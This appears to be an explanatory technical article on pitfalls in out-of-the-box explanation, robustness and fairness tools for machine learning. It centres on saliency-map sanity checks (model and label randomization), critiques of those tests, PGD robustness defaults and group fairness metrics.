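# Explanation, robustness and fairness tools used without checks: saliency sanity tests and the reuse of test sets

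## What the tools do and why their output needs checking

Machine-learning models learn their behavior from data, and nobody can tell why a neural network gave a particular answer by reading the millions of numbers inside it. Free software libraries now offer explanations of single predictions, scores for how well a model withstands deliberately altered inputs, and reports comparing a model's decisions across groups of people. Most of these take a few lines of code. Out-of-the-box use means running such a method with its default settings and accepting the output without testing whether it fits the task.

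Saliency maps are image-shaped arrays meant to score how much each input pixel matters to a model's output. An edge detector is an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, without using a model or training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several saliency maps with an edge detector's output and found that some looked strikingly similar to it. A person who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" will readily take the outline for the model's reason, but an edge detector would draw the same outline if the classifier were broken or if there were no classifier at all.

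### Data splits and gradients

A large network can memorize its training examples, so high accuracy on them proves little. Developers therefore divide their data. The training set fits the model's internal weights, the validation set serves for comparing versions and choosing settings, and the test set (also called a holdout) stays out of training and estimates performance on new data. For a model $f$ and $n$ labeled test examples, accuracy is

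$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

The accuracy of a model $f$ on test examples is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the population they came from, if nobody used those examples to build or choose $f$. With 50,000 images and a model that is right 75% of the time, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points.

Keeping test data separate from the data used for tuning is harder than it sounds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labeled photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, but the organizers did not release the test labels. Papers therefore report accuracy on the validation images, which researchers can also use for tuning. Researchers have treated shared datasets as benchmarks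 only since the 1980s, and theory courses tend to spend little time on the practice, according to *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021).

Most of the tools also need the gradient with respect to the input. Training involves calculating how the model's error changes as each weight changes. The same calculation can be run with the weights held fixed and the input varied. Suppose $x$ is an image, represented as a list of pixel values, and $S(x)$ is the model's score for one class, say "dog". The gradient $\partial S/\partial x$ has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the dog score would rise if that value increased very slightly and all else stayed the same. These rates apply only to very small changes, and larger changes to the image may affect the score quite differently.

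### Saliency methods

An attribution method assigns importance scores to input features; saliency methods are attribution methods used on images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition here, which partly explains why there are so many methods. Six of them matter most for the saliency experiments.

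The plain **gradient** takes the sensitivities just described as the explanation:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

**Gradient times input** multiplies each sensitivity by the value of the pixel itself ($\odot$ means entry by entry), which for a linear model gives exactly what each feature adds to the score:

$$E(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

**Integrated Gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies by the difference between the two:

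$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1\nabla S\big(p(t)\big)\,dt,\qquad p(t)=(1-t)\,\bar{x}+t\,x.$$

Here $\nabla S$ is again the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, and $p(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline $\bar{x}$ to the input $x$. The scores add up to $S(x)-S(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness.

**Guided Backpropagation** changes the gradient calculation at the network's ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. The ordinary calculation passes a signal $R$ back through a unit only if the unit was active. The guided version also discards the signal if it is negative:

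$$R_{\text{out}}=\mathbf{1}[z>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{in}}>0]\;R_{\text{in}}.$$

**Grad-CAM**, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each responding to some visual feature. It averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

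$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

**SmoothGrad** averages any explanation $E$ over $N$ copies of the input with random noise $g_i$ added, to make the map less speckled:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x+g_i),\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the classifier VGG. Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the positive values because they want the regions that raise the class's score, and negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. To recover fine detail, they enlarge the map to the size of the image and multiply it by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a combination they call Guided Grad-CAM.

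A one-variable function from Sundararajan and colleagues is enough to set these methods at odds. Take $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. Let the input be 2 and the baseline 0. The gradient at 2 is zero, and so is gradient times input, although $x$ is the only thing that could have moved the output. Integrated Gradients meets a slope of 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, exactly the change in output. SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient, with noise of standard deviation 1, gives about 0.16, since about 16% of the noisy copies land below 1 where the slope is; a user who picks less noise gets a smaller number. Guided Backpropagation returns zero for every input, even at $x=0.5$ where the output is still climbing, because the signal that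 reaches the ReLU is negative. (Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer and does not apply.)

Two further methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME samples new points near the input, labels them with the model, and fits a simpler model to those labels. The simpler model's coefficients or rules serve as the explanation. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019) break this procedure into its steps in *FAT Forensics*. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be added.

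Completeness does not determine which of these to believe. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, while the Shapley rule gives each variable half. Both sets of scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective, which seems right, so the scores depend partly on the user's choice of method.

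### Robustness scores and fairness metrics

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. "Slightly" needs a number, so researchers set a perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ and look for an $x'$ with

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\ne y,$$

where $y$ is the correct label and the norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Other norms are also in use. The standard search is projected gradient descent, which repeats the step

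$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(f(x_t),y))\big).$$

Projected gradient descent shifts every pixel by $\eta$ in the direction that increases the model's error $\ell$, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls back any pixel that has changed too much. The usual robustness score compares accuracy before and after such an attack, as in HEART-library's *Projected Gradient Descent* guide. Accuracy after an attack is only an upper limit on accuracy against the worst permitted alteration, because a better search might have found adversarial examples that this one missed.

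A fairness metric is a number comparing a model's decisions or errors across groups of people. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the model selects someone (for an interview, say), $Y=1$ that the person was in fact qualified, and $A$ the person's group. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1)\quad\text{for every group }a.$$

Equalized odds requires equal rates among the qualified and, separately, among the unqualified:

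$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a,Y=y)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every }a\text{ and }y.$$

Neither equalized odds nor demographic parity (equal selection rates across groups) implies the other, although Fairlearn's user guide *Common fairness metrics* calls equalized odds the stricter of the two. If $p_a$ is the share of qualified people in group $a$, the group's selection rate is $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p_a+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p_a)$, where TPR and FPR are the selection rates among the qualified and the unqualified. Equalized odds makes TPR and FPR the same in every group. If $p_a$ differs between groups, their selection rates can then match only if TPR equals FPR, which means the model selects qualified and unqualified people equally often. A person has to choose which criterion to give up, because a library can't make that choice.

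### What a default call returns

Captum is a library of attribution methods for models written in PyTorch, a common programming framework. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page, a user passes in an image and a class number and gets back an array of the same size as the image. By default, the code approximates the integral with 50 steps and uses zero as the baseline. A zero baseline is a black image only if the pixel values start at zero. Many image pipelines first subtract the dataset's average color, which makes the zero baseline a flat, grayish image. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero, but the default call leaves this check to the user. Captum can report how far the attributions fall short of completeness, but this option is off by default and tests only the numerical integration, so it would not detect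 a badly chosen baseline.

The SHAP library returns an object whose main parts are a base value (the model's average output on some background data), one score per feature, and a copy of the input. By default, SHAP picks the estimation algorithm itself. In an example from SHAP's *Migrating to the new “Explanation” API*, the base value is −2.70 and the twelve feature scores sum to −2.60, so the model's output was about −5.30. Any other split of −2.60 among the features would give the same total, so checking that the total matches the output doesn't test the individual scores.

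The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox provides attacks for testing robustness. Its attack functions return an array of altered inputs, and the user has to measure accuracy on them. Its projected gradient descent attack defaults to a bound of 0.3, a step of 0.1, 100 iterations and no random starting points. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.3 allows changes large enough for a person to see easily. If they run from 0 to 255, the same bound is less than a third of one gray level, which makes the attack 255 times weaker. The code runs in both cases, but in the second the model may look much more robust than it is. Using a single starting point can also make the attack fail, because a search that starts where the gradient is exactly zero never moves.

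In AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), the user names a privileged and an unprivileged group, and a single object then offers some seventy methods, a few of them aliases. One method returns the average odds difference, which is the mean of the gap in FPR and the gap in TPR. This value can be 0 even when the odds are unequal, because the gaps are signed and can cancel, although the documentation says that 0 indicates equality of odds. If the unprivileged group has an FPR 0.2 higher and a TPR 0.2 lower, the model is worse for that group on both measures, yet the method returns 0. The same object has a version that uses absolute values, for which 0 does indicate equality of odds.

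Fairlearn's demographic parity function returns the largest group selection rate minus the smallest, and its equalized odds function returns the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. Neither function reports how many people its result is based on. The guide's toy data cover 18 people in three groups, with a demographic parity difference of 0.25 and an equalized odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible value. The 1.0 comes from three people, because the model selected both unqualified members of group a and rejected the only unqualified member of group b. If it had also selected that one person, the equalized odds difference would have dropped to 0.33, and the demographic parity difference would have stayed at 0.25.

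### Three questions to ask of an output

A tool's output should depend on the thing people take it to describe. The edge detector's output does not depend on the model, and a saliency method can be tested by changing the model and seeing whether the map changes too. Inspecting the map more closely is not enough, because a map that highlights the background may accurately describe a bad classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method.

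A score may also fail to hold on new data. An accuracy figure can be correct for one set of images and still mislead if researchers chose the model because it did well on that set, or if later images come from a different source. Similarly, a robustness score measured against one set of attacks may not hold against new ones.

A metric can be correctly computed and stable on fresh data but irrelevant to the decision at hand. Fairlearn gives the example of the "four-fifths rule", by which people call a model fair if the lowest group selection rate is at least 80% of the highest. The threshold comes from US employment law, where falling below it is initial evidence of discrimination and a court would still look for a causal link. A hospital that ranks patients for treatment can compute the ratio with the same function, but a result of 0.81 doesn't show whether it treated the sickest patients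 in each group.

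## Randomizing the model and the labels in the 2018 saliency experiments

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This erases everything the network learned, so a saliency map that looks the same afterwards can't have shown what the network had learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two tests. The parameter randomization test compares a method's map for a trained network with its map for the same network after its weights are randomized. The label randomization test, which the paper calls the data randomization test, compares a method's maps for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on shuffled labels. The second network still has to fit its training data, but shuffling has removed any real relationship between the images and their labels. The paper gives the example of CT scans, where an explanation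 that stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

Adebayo and colleagues use the word "invariance" for a change to the model or the data that doesn't change the explanation. An invariance isn't a defect in an edge detector, but someone debugging a classifier should reject a method whose maps stay the same when the model's weights change.

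The first version of the experiment appeared in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. In it, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that explanations for networks with random weights were much like those for trained networks, both visually and by numerical measures. They guessed that low-level features dominate the explanations and that a network's architecture largely fixes those features before any training. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in a 2018 note, and the longer paper was partly an answer to their criticisms.

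### How the experiments removed what the networks had learned

In cascading randomization, the experimenter replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputes the map, then does the same for each layer below in turn until the whole network is random. The first step alone makes the predictions meaningless, because the output layer turns the features below it into class scores. The feature detectors in the lower layers still work at that point. A map that explains why the network answered "junco" should therefore change at the first step.

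Single-layer randomization replaces the weights of one layer with random values and keeps the trained weights in all the others. This shows which layers a saliency map depends on. Cascading randomization can't show this because the layers randomized in earlier steps stay randomized.

The largest network was Inception v3, a publicly available ImageNet classifier whose five top-ranked labels include the correct one 93.9% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues randomized its filter weights, bias terms and normalization variables in 17 blocks. They also trained two kinds of small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. One kind was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers, which reached 99.2% accuracy on held-out digits. The other was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every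 unit of the next layer, and it reached 98.7%. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

For the label test they shuffled all the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained each network until it was right on more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorizing, and on test images these networks did no better than guessing. Each saliency method then explained the honestly trained network and the memorizing one on the same test images. Shuffling labels is a subtler kind of damage than randomizing weights, because the memorizing network has real, highly structured weights. (One of the paper's anonymous reviewers doubted this test for that reason, since the features that help to memorize an image might be the ones that help to classify it.)

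### Four measures of similarity

The experiments used four measures to compare saliency maps, because two maps can be alike in several ways. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. Adebayo and colleagues computed it once on the absolute values of the scores and once with the signs kept. The choice matters because people often display absolute values, which make a pixel that lowers the class score look the same as one that raises it.

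The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within windows five pixels wide. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, counts the edge directions in each cell and correlates the counts from the two maps. Both measures were designed for natural images, so the experiments used them only for ImageNet.

To establish what counts as a low similarity score, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise. For the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the average on every measure was within 0.005 of zero. Pairs of noise images scored at most 0.078. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore far higher than chance would produce between unrelated images. However, this calibration doesn't show how much similarity to expect between two maps that share only the input image,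 a comparison that turned out to be important.

Adebayo and colleagues first rescaled all maps to run from −1 to 1. This discards the overall size of the scores, and with it the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. They defend the choice by arguing that a viewer can't see the total of the scores anyway, but Sundararajan and Taly, in *A Note about*, printed the total under each of their MNIST maps.

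### Which methods changed

The plain gradient's maps lost their resemblance to the originals as the upper layers of the network were randomized, and they changed substantially when the labels were shuffled, as did SmoothGrad's. Grad-CAM's maps also changed under weight randomization, and with shuffled labels they broke up into disconnected patches. The paper counts both the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing. On Inception v3, however, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores are at the top of the plot, together with those of the methods that failed, so a user who relied on SSIM alone would have failed it. The scores are probably high because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, so any two of them have large flat areas in common.

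Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the model randomization test. Adebayo and colleagues report that the maps from these methods did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the model they randomized, and barely changed when they randomized a single layer. They also tested an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages in months from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network. Both maps showed crisp bone outlines, so a doctor could not tell from either one whether the network had been trained.

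Part of this result came from a bug in the 2018 code. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) repeated the cascade on VGG-16, an image classifier, and got different maps for Guided Backpropagation. They found that the bug had kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM unchanged when the early layers were randomized. In their own run, randomizing the final layer still left the Guided Backpropagation maps unchanged. The main finding therefore holds in a narrower form. Guided Backpropagation is not sensitive to the layers that decide between classes, but it does depend on the early ones. The bone-age comparison used a fully random network, which is the case the bug affected, so its result may also be wrong if the same code produced it.

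An anonymous conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues had already remarked that its Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to its Guided Backpropagation maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so the product should be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero, but in one picture it wasn't. Randomization also changes the Grad-CAM map, which should change at least the coarse shading of the product. The failure of Guided Grad-CAM therefore seems the least secure of the 2018 results.

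Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The bird was still recognizable in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the rank correlation on absolute values, SSIM and HOG all reflected this resemblance. The rank correlation with signs, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In the label test, the signs also changed but the digit was still plainly visible, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake the map from the network that had memorized shuffled labels for a legitimate one. Guided Backpropagation's map did change visibly with shuffled labels, but most of the digit still had positive scores.

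### Why the picture stays while the signs scramble

A linear model with four pixels reproduces this. The model is $f(x)=w\cdot x$ and the input is $x=(0,0,1,2)$, in which the first two pixels are blank. Suppose training produced the weights $w=(3,-1,2,-1)$ and randomization replaced them with $(-1,2,-1,1)$. The gradient of a linear model equals its weights for every input.

| Method | Trained | Randomized | Rank correlation, absolute values | Rank correlation, with signs |
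|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1, 2, −1) | (−1, 2, −1, 1) | −0.54 | −0.89 |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, 2, −2) | (0, 0, −1, 2) | 0.94 | −1 |

For gradient times input, the absolute values are $(0,0,2,2)$ and $(0,0,1,2)$. Tied values share their average rank, so the ranks are $(1.5,1.5,3.5,3.5)$ and $(1.5,1.5,3,4)$, and their correlation is about 0.94. With the signs kept, the ranks are $(2.5,2.5,4,1)$ and $(2.5,2.5,1,4)$, and their correlation is $-1$. The 0.94 is high because the blank pixels score zero under any weights, so they share the lowest rank in both maps, and this match outweighs the difference in the other pixels. The plain gradient is not forced to zero at blank pixels, and its two maps disagree whether or not the signs are kept.

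The value is exactly −1 only because of these particular numbers. Over thousands of pixels, random signs match the trained model's signs about half the time, so the correlation is near zero, as on Inception v3.

The same row of the table holds for Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. For a linear model the gradient is $w$ at every point on the path from the baseline $\bar{x}$ to the input, so

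$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1 w\,dt=(x-\bar{x})\odot w.$$

The 2018 paper mistakenly prints $(x-\bar{x})\odot w/2$ here, because an extra factor of the integration variable got into the integral and integrates to one half. Completeness requires the scores to add up to $f(x)-f(0)$, which is 1 with the randomized weights above. The scores $(0,0,-1,2)$ add up to 1, while the halved scores would add up to 0.5. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because halving every score changes neither the ranking of the pixels nor the rescaled map.

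The four-pixel example fits MNIST digits well because they are mostly blank, but photographs contain few exact zeros. To test whether the input still dominates in photographs, Adebayo and colleagues kept ImageNet images fixed and replaced the gradient with random vectors. For each image $x$, they drew two unrelated vectors $u$ and $v$ and compared $x\odot u$ with $x\odot v$. The products stayed similar on the measures they used, even as they increased the noise. Gradients of real networks also tend to look like noise, so multiplying them by the input may mostly return the input.

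One reviewer blamed the multiplication by pixel value in gradient times input, which gives zero a special role. That makes some sense in MNIST, where zero means no pen stroke. In a photograph, zero means black, and a black pixel may matter a great deal to the classification, but gradient times input always scores it zero.

### Where the edges come from

Some maps look like line drawings even when nothing has been multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues trace this to convolution, using about the simplest convolutional network possible. It takes a gray image $x$, slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over it, applies a ReLU $\sigma$ at each position and adds up the results:

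$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\sigma\big((w*x)_{ij}\big).$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive, so that the ReLU lets it through, and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient for one pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}.$$

In this formula, the gradient depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are on. The pixel's brightness doesn't appear in it. In an evenly lit region the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same value. Near an edge some are on and others off, so the value is different.

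A single row of pixels shows the effect. Let the brightness be 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, 9 and the filter $(2,-3,2)$. The filter's response is positive everywhere except at the first bright pixel, where it is $2\cdot1-3\cdot9+2\cdot9=-7$. The gradients for the six inner pixels come out as 1, 1, −1, 4, −1, 1. The dark stretch and the bright stretch both get 1, although one is nine times brighter than the other, and only the step between them stands out. Nobody trained this filter. (Not every filter does this. If all its weights are positive, every ReLU stays on and the gradient is the same everywhere.)

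This derivation covers one layer. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may hold for stacked layers, and one reviewer found the argument hand-wavy. Another pointed out that a one-layer convolutional network is a kind of edge detector with pooling, so a map full of edges could be a correct explanation of it.

The comparison with an edge detector has a similar weakness. On photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and a terrier, Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps closest to the edge detector's output by SSIM. Their maps also changed least under randomization. Adebayo and colleagues then erased everything but the edges from an image and computed the maps again. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as before. But trained networks do use edges, as the reviewers noted, so a faithful map could also resemble an edge detector's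 output. The resemblance is a reason to be suspicious, but the randomization results are stronger evidence.

### Guided Backpropagation partly redraws its input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why Guided Backpropagation behaves as it does. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, they proved that the method approximately returns the input image in a simple random network.

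Their network has one convolutional layer with many filters, a ReLU and an output layer, and all the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Consider one small patch $y$ of the image. Filter $w_i$ responds to it if $w_i\cdot y>0$, and an output weight $V_i$ connects that response to the class score. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back, so the patch receives

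$$\sum_i\max(V_i,0)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]\;w_i.$$

The filters that respond are the ones that point to the same side as the patch. When many of them are added up, their sideways parts cancel, and what remains points along $y$. The average contribution of one filter is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V,0)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\,w\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

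The method thus returns each patch up to a scale factor, and the overlapping patches together reproduce approximately the whole image, whichever class is being explained. The plain gradient differs only in using $V_i$ instead of $\max(V_i,0)$ in the backward calculation. Because $V_i$ averages zero, the contributions cancel and leave only noise.

The number of filters this takes grows with patch size. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colors, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 takes at most on the order of a thousand filters. Without small patches, the effect nearly disappears. A network where every hidden unit sees the whole image gave a worse picture with 70,000 units than a convolutional network gave with 64 filters.

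In a trained network, the weights are not random and the recovery is only partial. The first layer responds mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers filter out more of the background. The result looks like a clean drawing of the main object, which is what a person hopes to see in an explanation. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is nearly the same for every class, because the units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have very similar distributions of weights.

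To check this, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

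Another experiment, by Nie and colleagues, bears directly on the bug in the 2018 code. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a given layer and left the later layers random. Once all the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the remaining layers were trained or random. But the map from a completely random VGG-16 reproduced every fine detail, including the background, while the map from the trained network left the background out. This agrees with the corrected result of Sixt and colleagues, not with the claim that the map never changes.

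### Other methods with the same problem

Guided Backpropagation belongs to a family of methods that change the rules for passing signals backward through the network. Sixt and colleagues tested eight of these methods on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and found that the maps of all but one hardly depended on the later layers. The failures included common forms of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which researchers have used on brain scans of Alzheimer's patients. With VGG-16, LRP produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture containing both animals.

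For several of these methods the cause is a fact about matrices. They pass only positive scores backward, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices comes close to having rank 1, which means that it can be written as $C=c\,\gamma^{\top}$. Then for any starting vector $v$,

$$Cv=c\,(\gamma^{\top}v),$$

and since $\gamma^{\top}v$ is a single number, the result always points in the direction $c$. The starting vector carries the information about which class to explain, and all it can do is stretch or flip the map. Take the matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ and apply it three times to $(1,0)$ and to $(0,1)$. The results are $(14,13)$ and $(13,14)$. Two vectors that began at right angles now point in nearly the same direction, after only three layers. The method that passed, DeepLIFT, lets positive and negative scores mix on the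 way back, and when Sixt and colleagues took the mixing out, it failed as well.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) analyzed both kinds of failure in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They extended the theorem of Nie and colleagues to LRP and other methods, and showed that the random weights need not follow a normal distribution as long as they favor no direction. When they set most of the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16 to zero instead of randomizing them, the maps lost much of their content. Randomization leaves the maps intact, but they do respond to some other kinds of damage in the upper layers. "Insensitive to randomization" is therefore a more accurate description than "insensitive to the model".

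### Failing rules out some uses, and passing certifies nothing

Adebayo and colleagues conclude only that a method that fails a test is unsuitable for tasks that depend on what the test randomized. If its maps ignore the weights, they are unsuitable for debugging a model, and if they ignore the labels, they can't show what relationship between images and labels the model learned. The method may still suit other tasks. A map that is the same for trained and random weights can depend on the architecture, and random convolutional networks are already useful for jobs such as removing noise from images. Under the paper's conclusion, such a map could still be used for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, though few users of saliency maps seem likely to have such a task.

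Passing the two tests is much weaker evidence about a method than failing them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes its work as a step toward more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods", and its reviewers likewise read the tests as conditions that any explanation must meet. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, also calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that seeded a random-number generator with a network's weights and returned the noise as its explanation would pass both tests.

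Researchers still run the cascade on new methods, though later experiments have raised objections to it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes only the last three layers of VGG-16 and treats the result as one of several diagnostics. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes every layer and reports the rank correlation on absolute values and the HOG measure. It deliberately omits SSIM because SSIM can stay high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. It also omits the rank correlation with signs, the only one of the four measures used in 2018 that showed the change in Integrated Gradients. A new method whose maps kept their visual structure but had their signs scrambled would therefore score as badly as Guided Backpropagation on this version of the test.

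## Experiments that tested the randomization tests

The similarity measure is one of several settings that can change the outcome of a parameter randomization test. The experimenter also decides whether to keep the signs of the scores, how to rescale the maps, which layers to randomize first, and which network and images to use. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, includes the test, so people can run it with its default settings and accept the resulting number, just as they do with saliency maps.

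Critics have objected to how experimenters preprocess the maps, the choice of task, the effect of noise on the scores, and how much of the network remains intact after randomization. None disputes that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model.

### Signs and blank pixels

In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied to the workshop version of the experiment, which compared absolute values. They repeated the cascade on 50 MNIST images and computed the rank correlation in three ways. When they used absolute values over all pixels, the correlation stayed near 1 however much of the network was random. When they used absolute values over only the non-black pixels, it dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. When they kept the signs, it fell to 0.

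The value near 1 comes from the blank pixels, which score zero under any weights and make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. Suppose two large maps have a fraction $k$ of their pixels at zero in the same places and unrelated positive scores everywhere else. Working through the tied ranks gives an expected correlation of

$$\rho=\frac{3k}{3k+(1-k)^2}.$$

The value is 0.86 for $k=0.5$ and 0.98 for $k=0.8$, so two networks with nothing in common would seem to have almost identical explanations.

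The correlation of 0.4 has a similar cause. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by each pixel's brightness, which is the same in both maps. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the digits by random vectors instead of gradients, the products still had an average correlation of 0.42 on the pixels that weren't black. A correlation of 0.4 between the maps for the trained and randomized networks is therefore about what this method would give if the two networks' gradients were unrelated.

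Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the experiment had failed to show that Integrated Gradients is untrustworthy. Their reply is stronger on the numbers than on the pictures. They recommend showing positive and negative scores in separate channels, and in their own pictures parts of an "8" switch from positive to negative as the layers become random. Someone who displays absolute values won't see this switch, so the 2018 criticism holds for unsigned maps. The test should use the same preprocessing as the picture the user will see.

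The way maps are rescaled also affects the test. Adebayo and colleagues stretched every map to a fixed range, which makes the result depend on the most extreme pixels. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object that extremes are unstable, because with normally distributed scores the largest one grows with the number of pixels. They instead divide each map by the square root of its average squared score, which leaves zero at zero and keeps the signs.

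### Tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network that responds to any ink may well highlight it too. The two maps would agree even if the saliency method had no fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects.

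Their graph has four parts: the task, the image, the model (trained or random) and the saliency map. The image and the model both affect the map. The task affects the model, because the network trains on it, and it also affects which images the experimenter explains. The model and the map are therefore connected by a second route, which runs back from the model to the task and then through the image to the map. Yona and Greenfeld call this confounding. Their remedy is to measure the effect of training separately for each task $t$ and then average over the tasks:

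$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x).$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the map for image $x$ and model $M$, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. The 2018 test is the special case with only ordinary tasks, such as recognizing digits.

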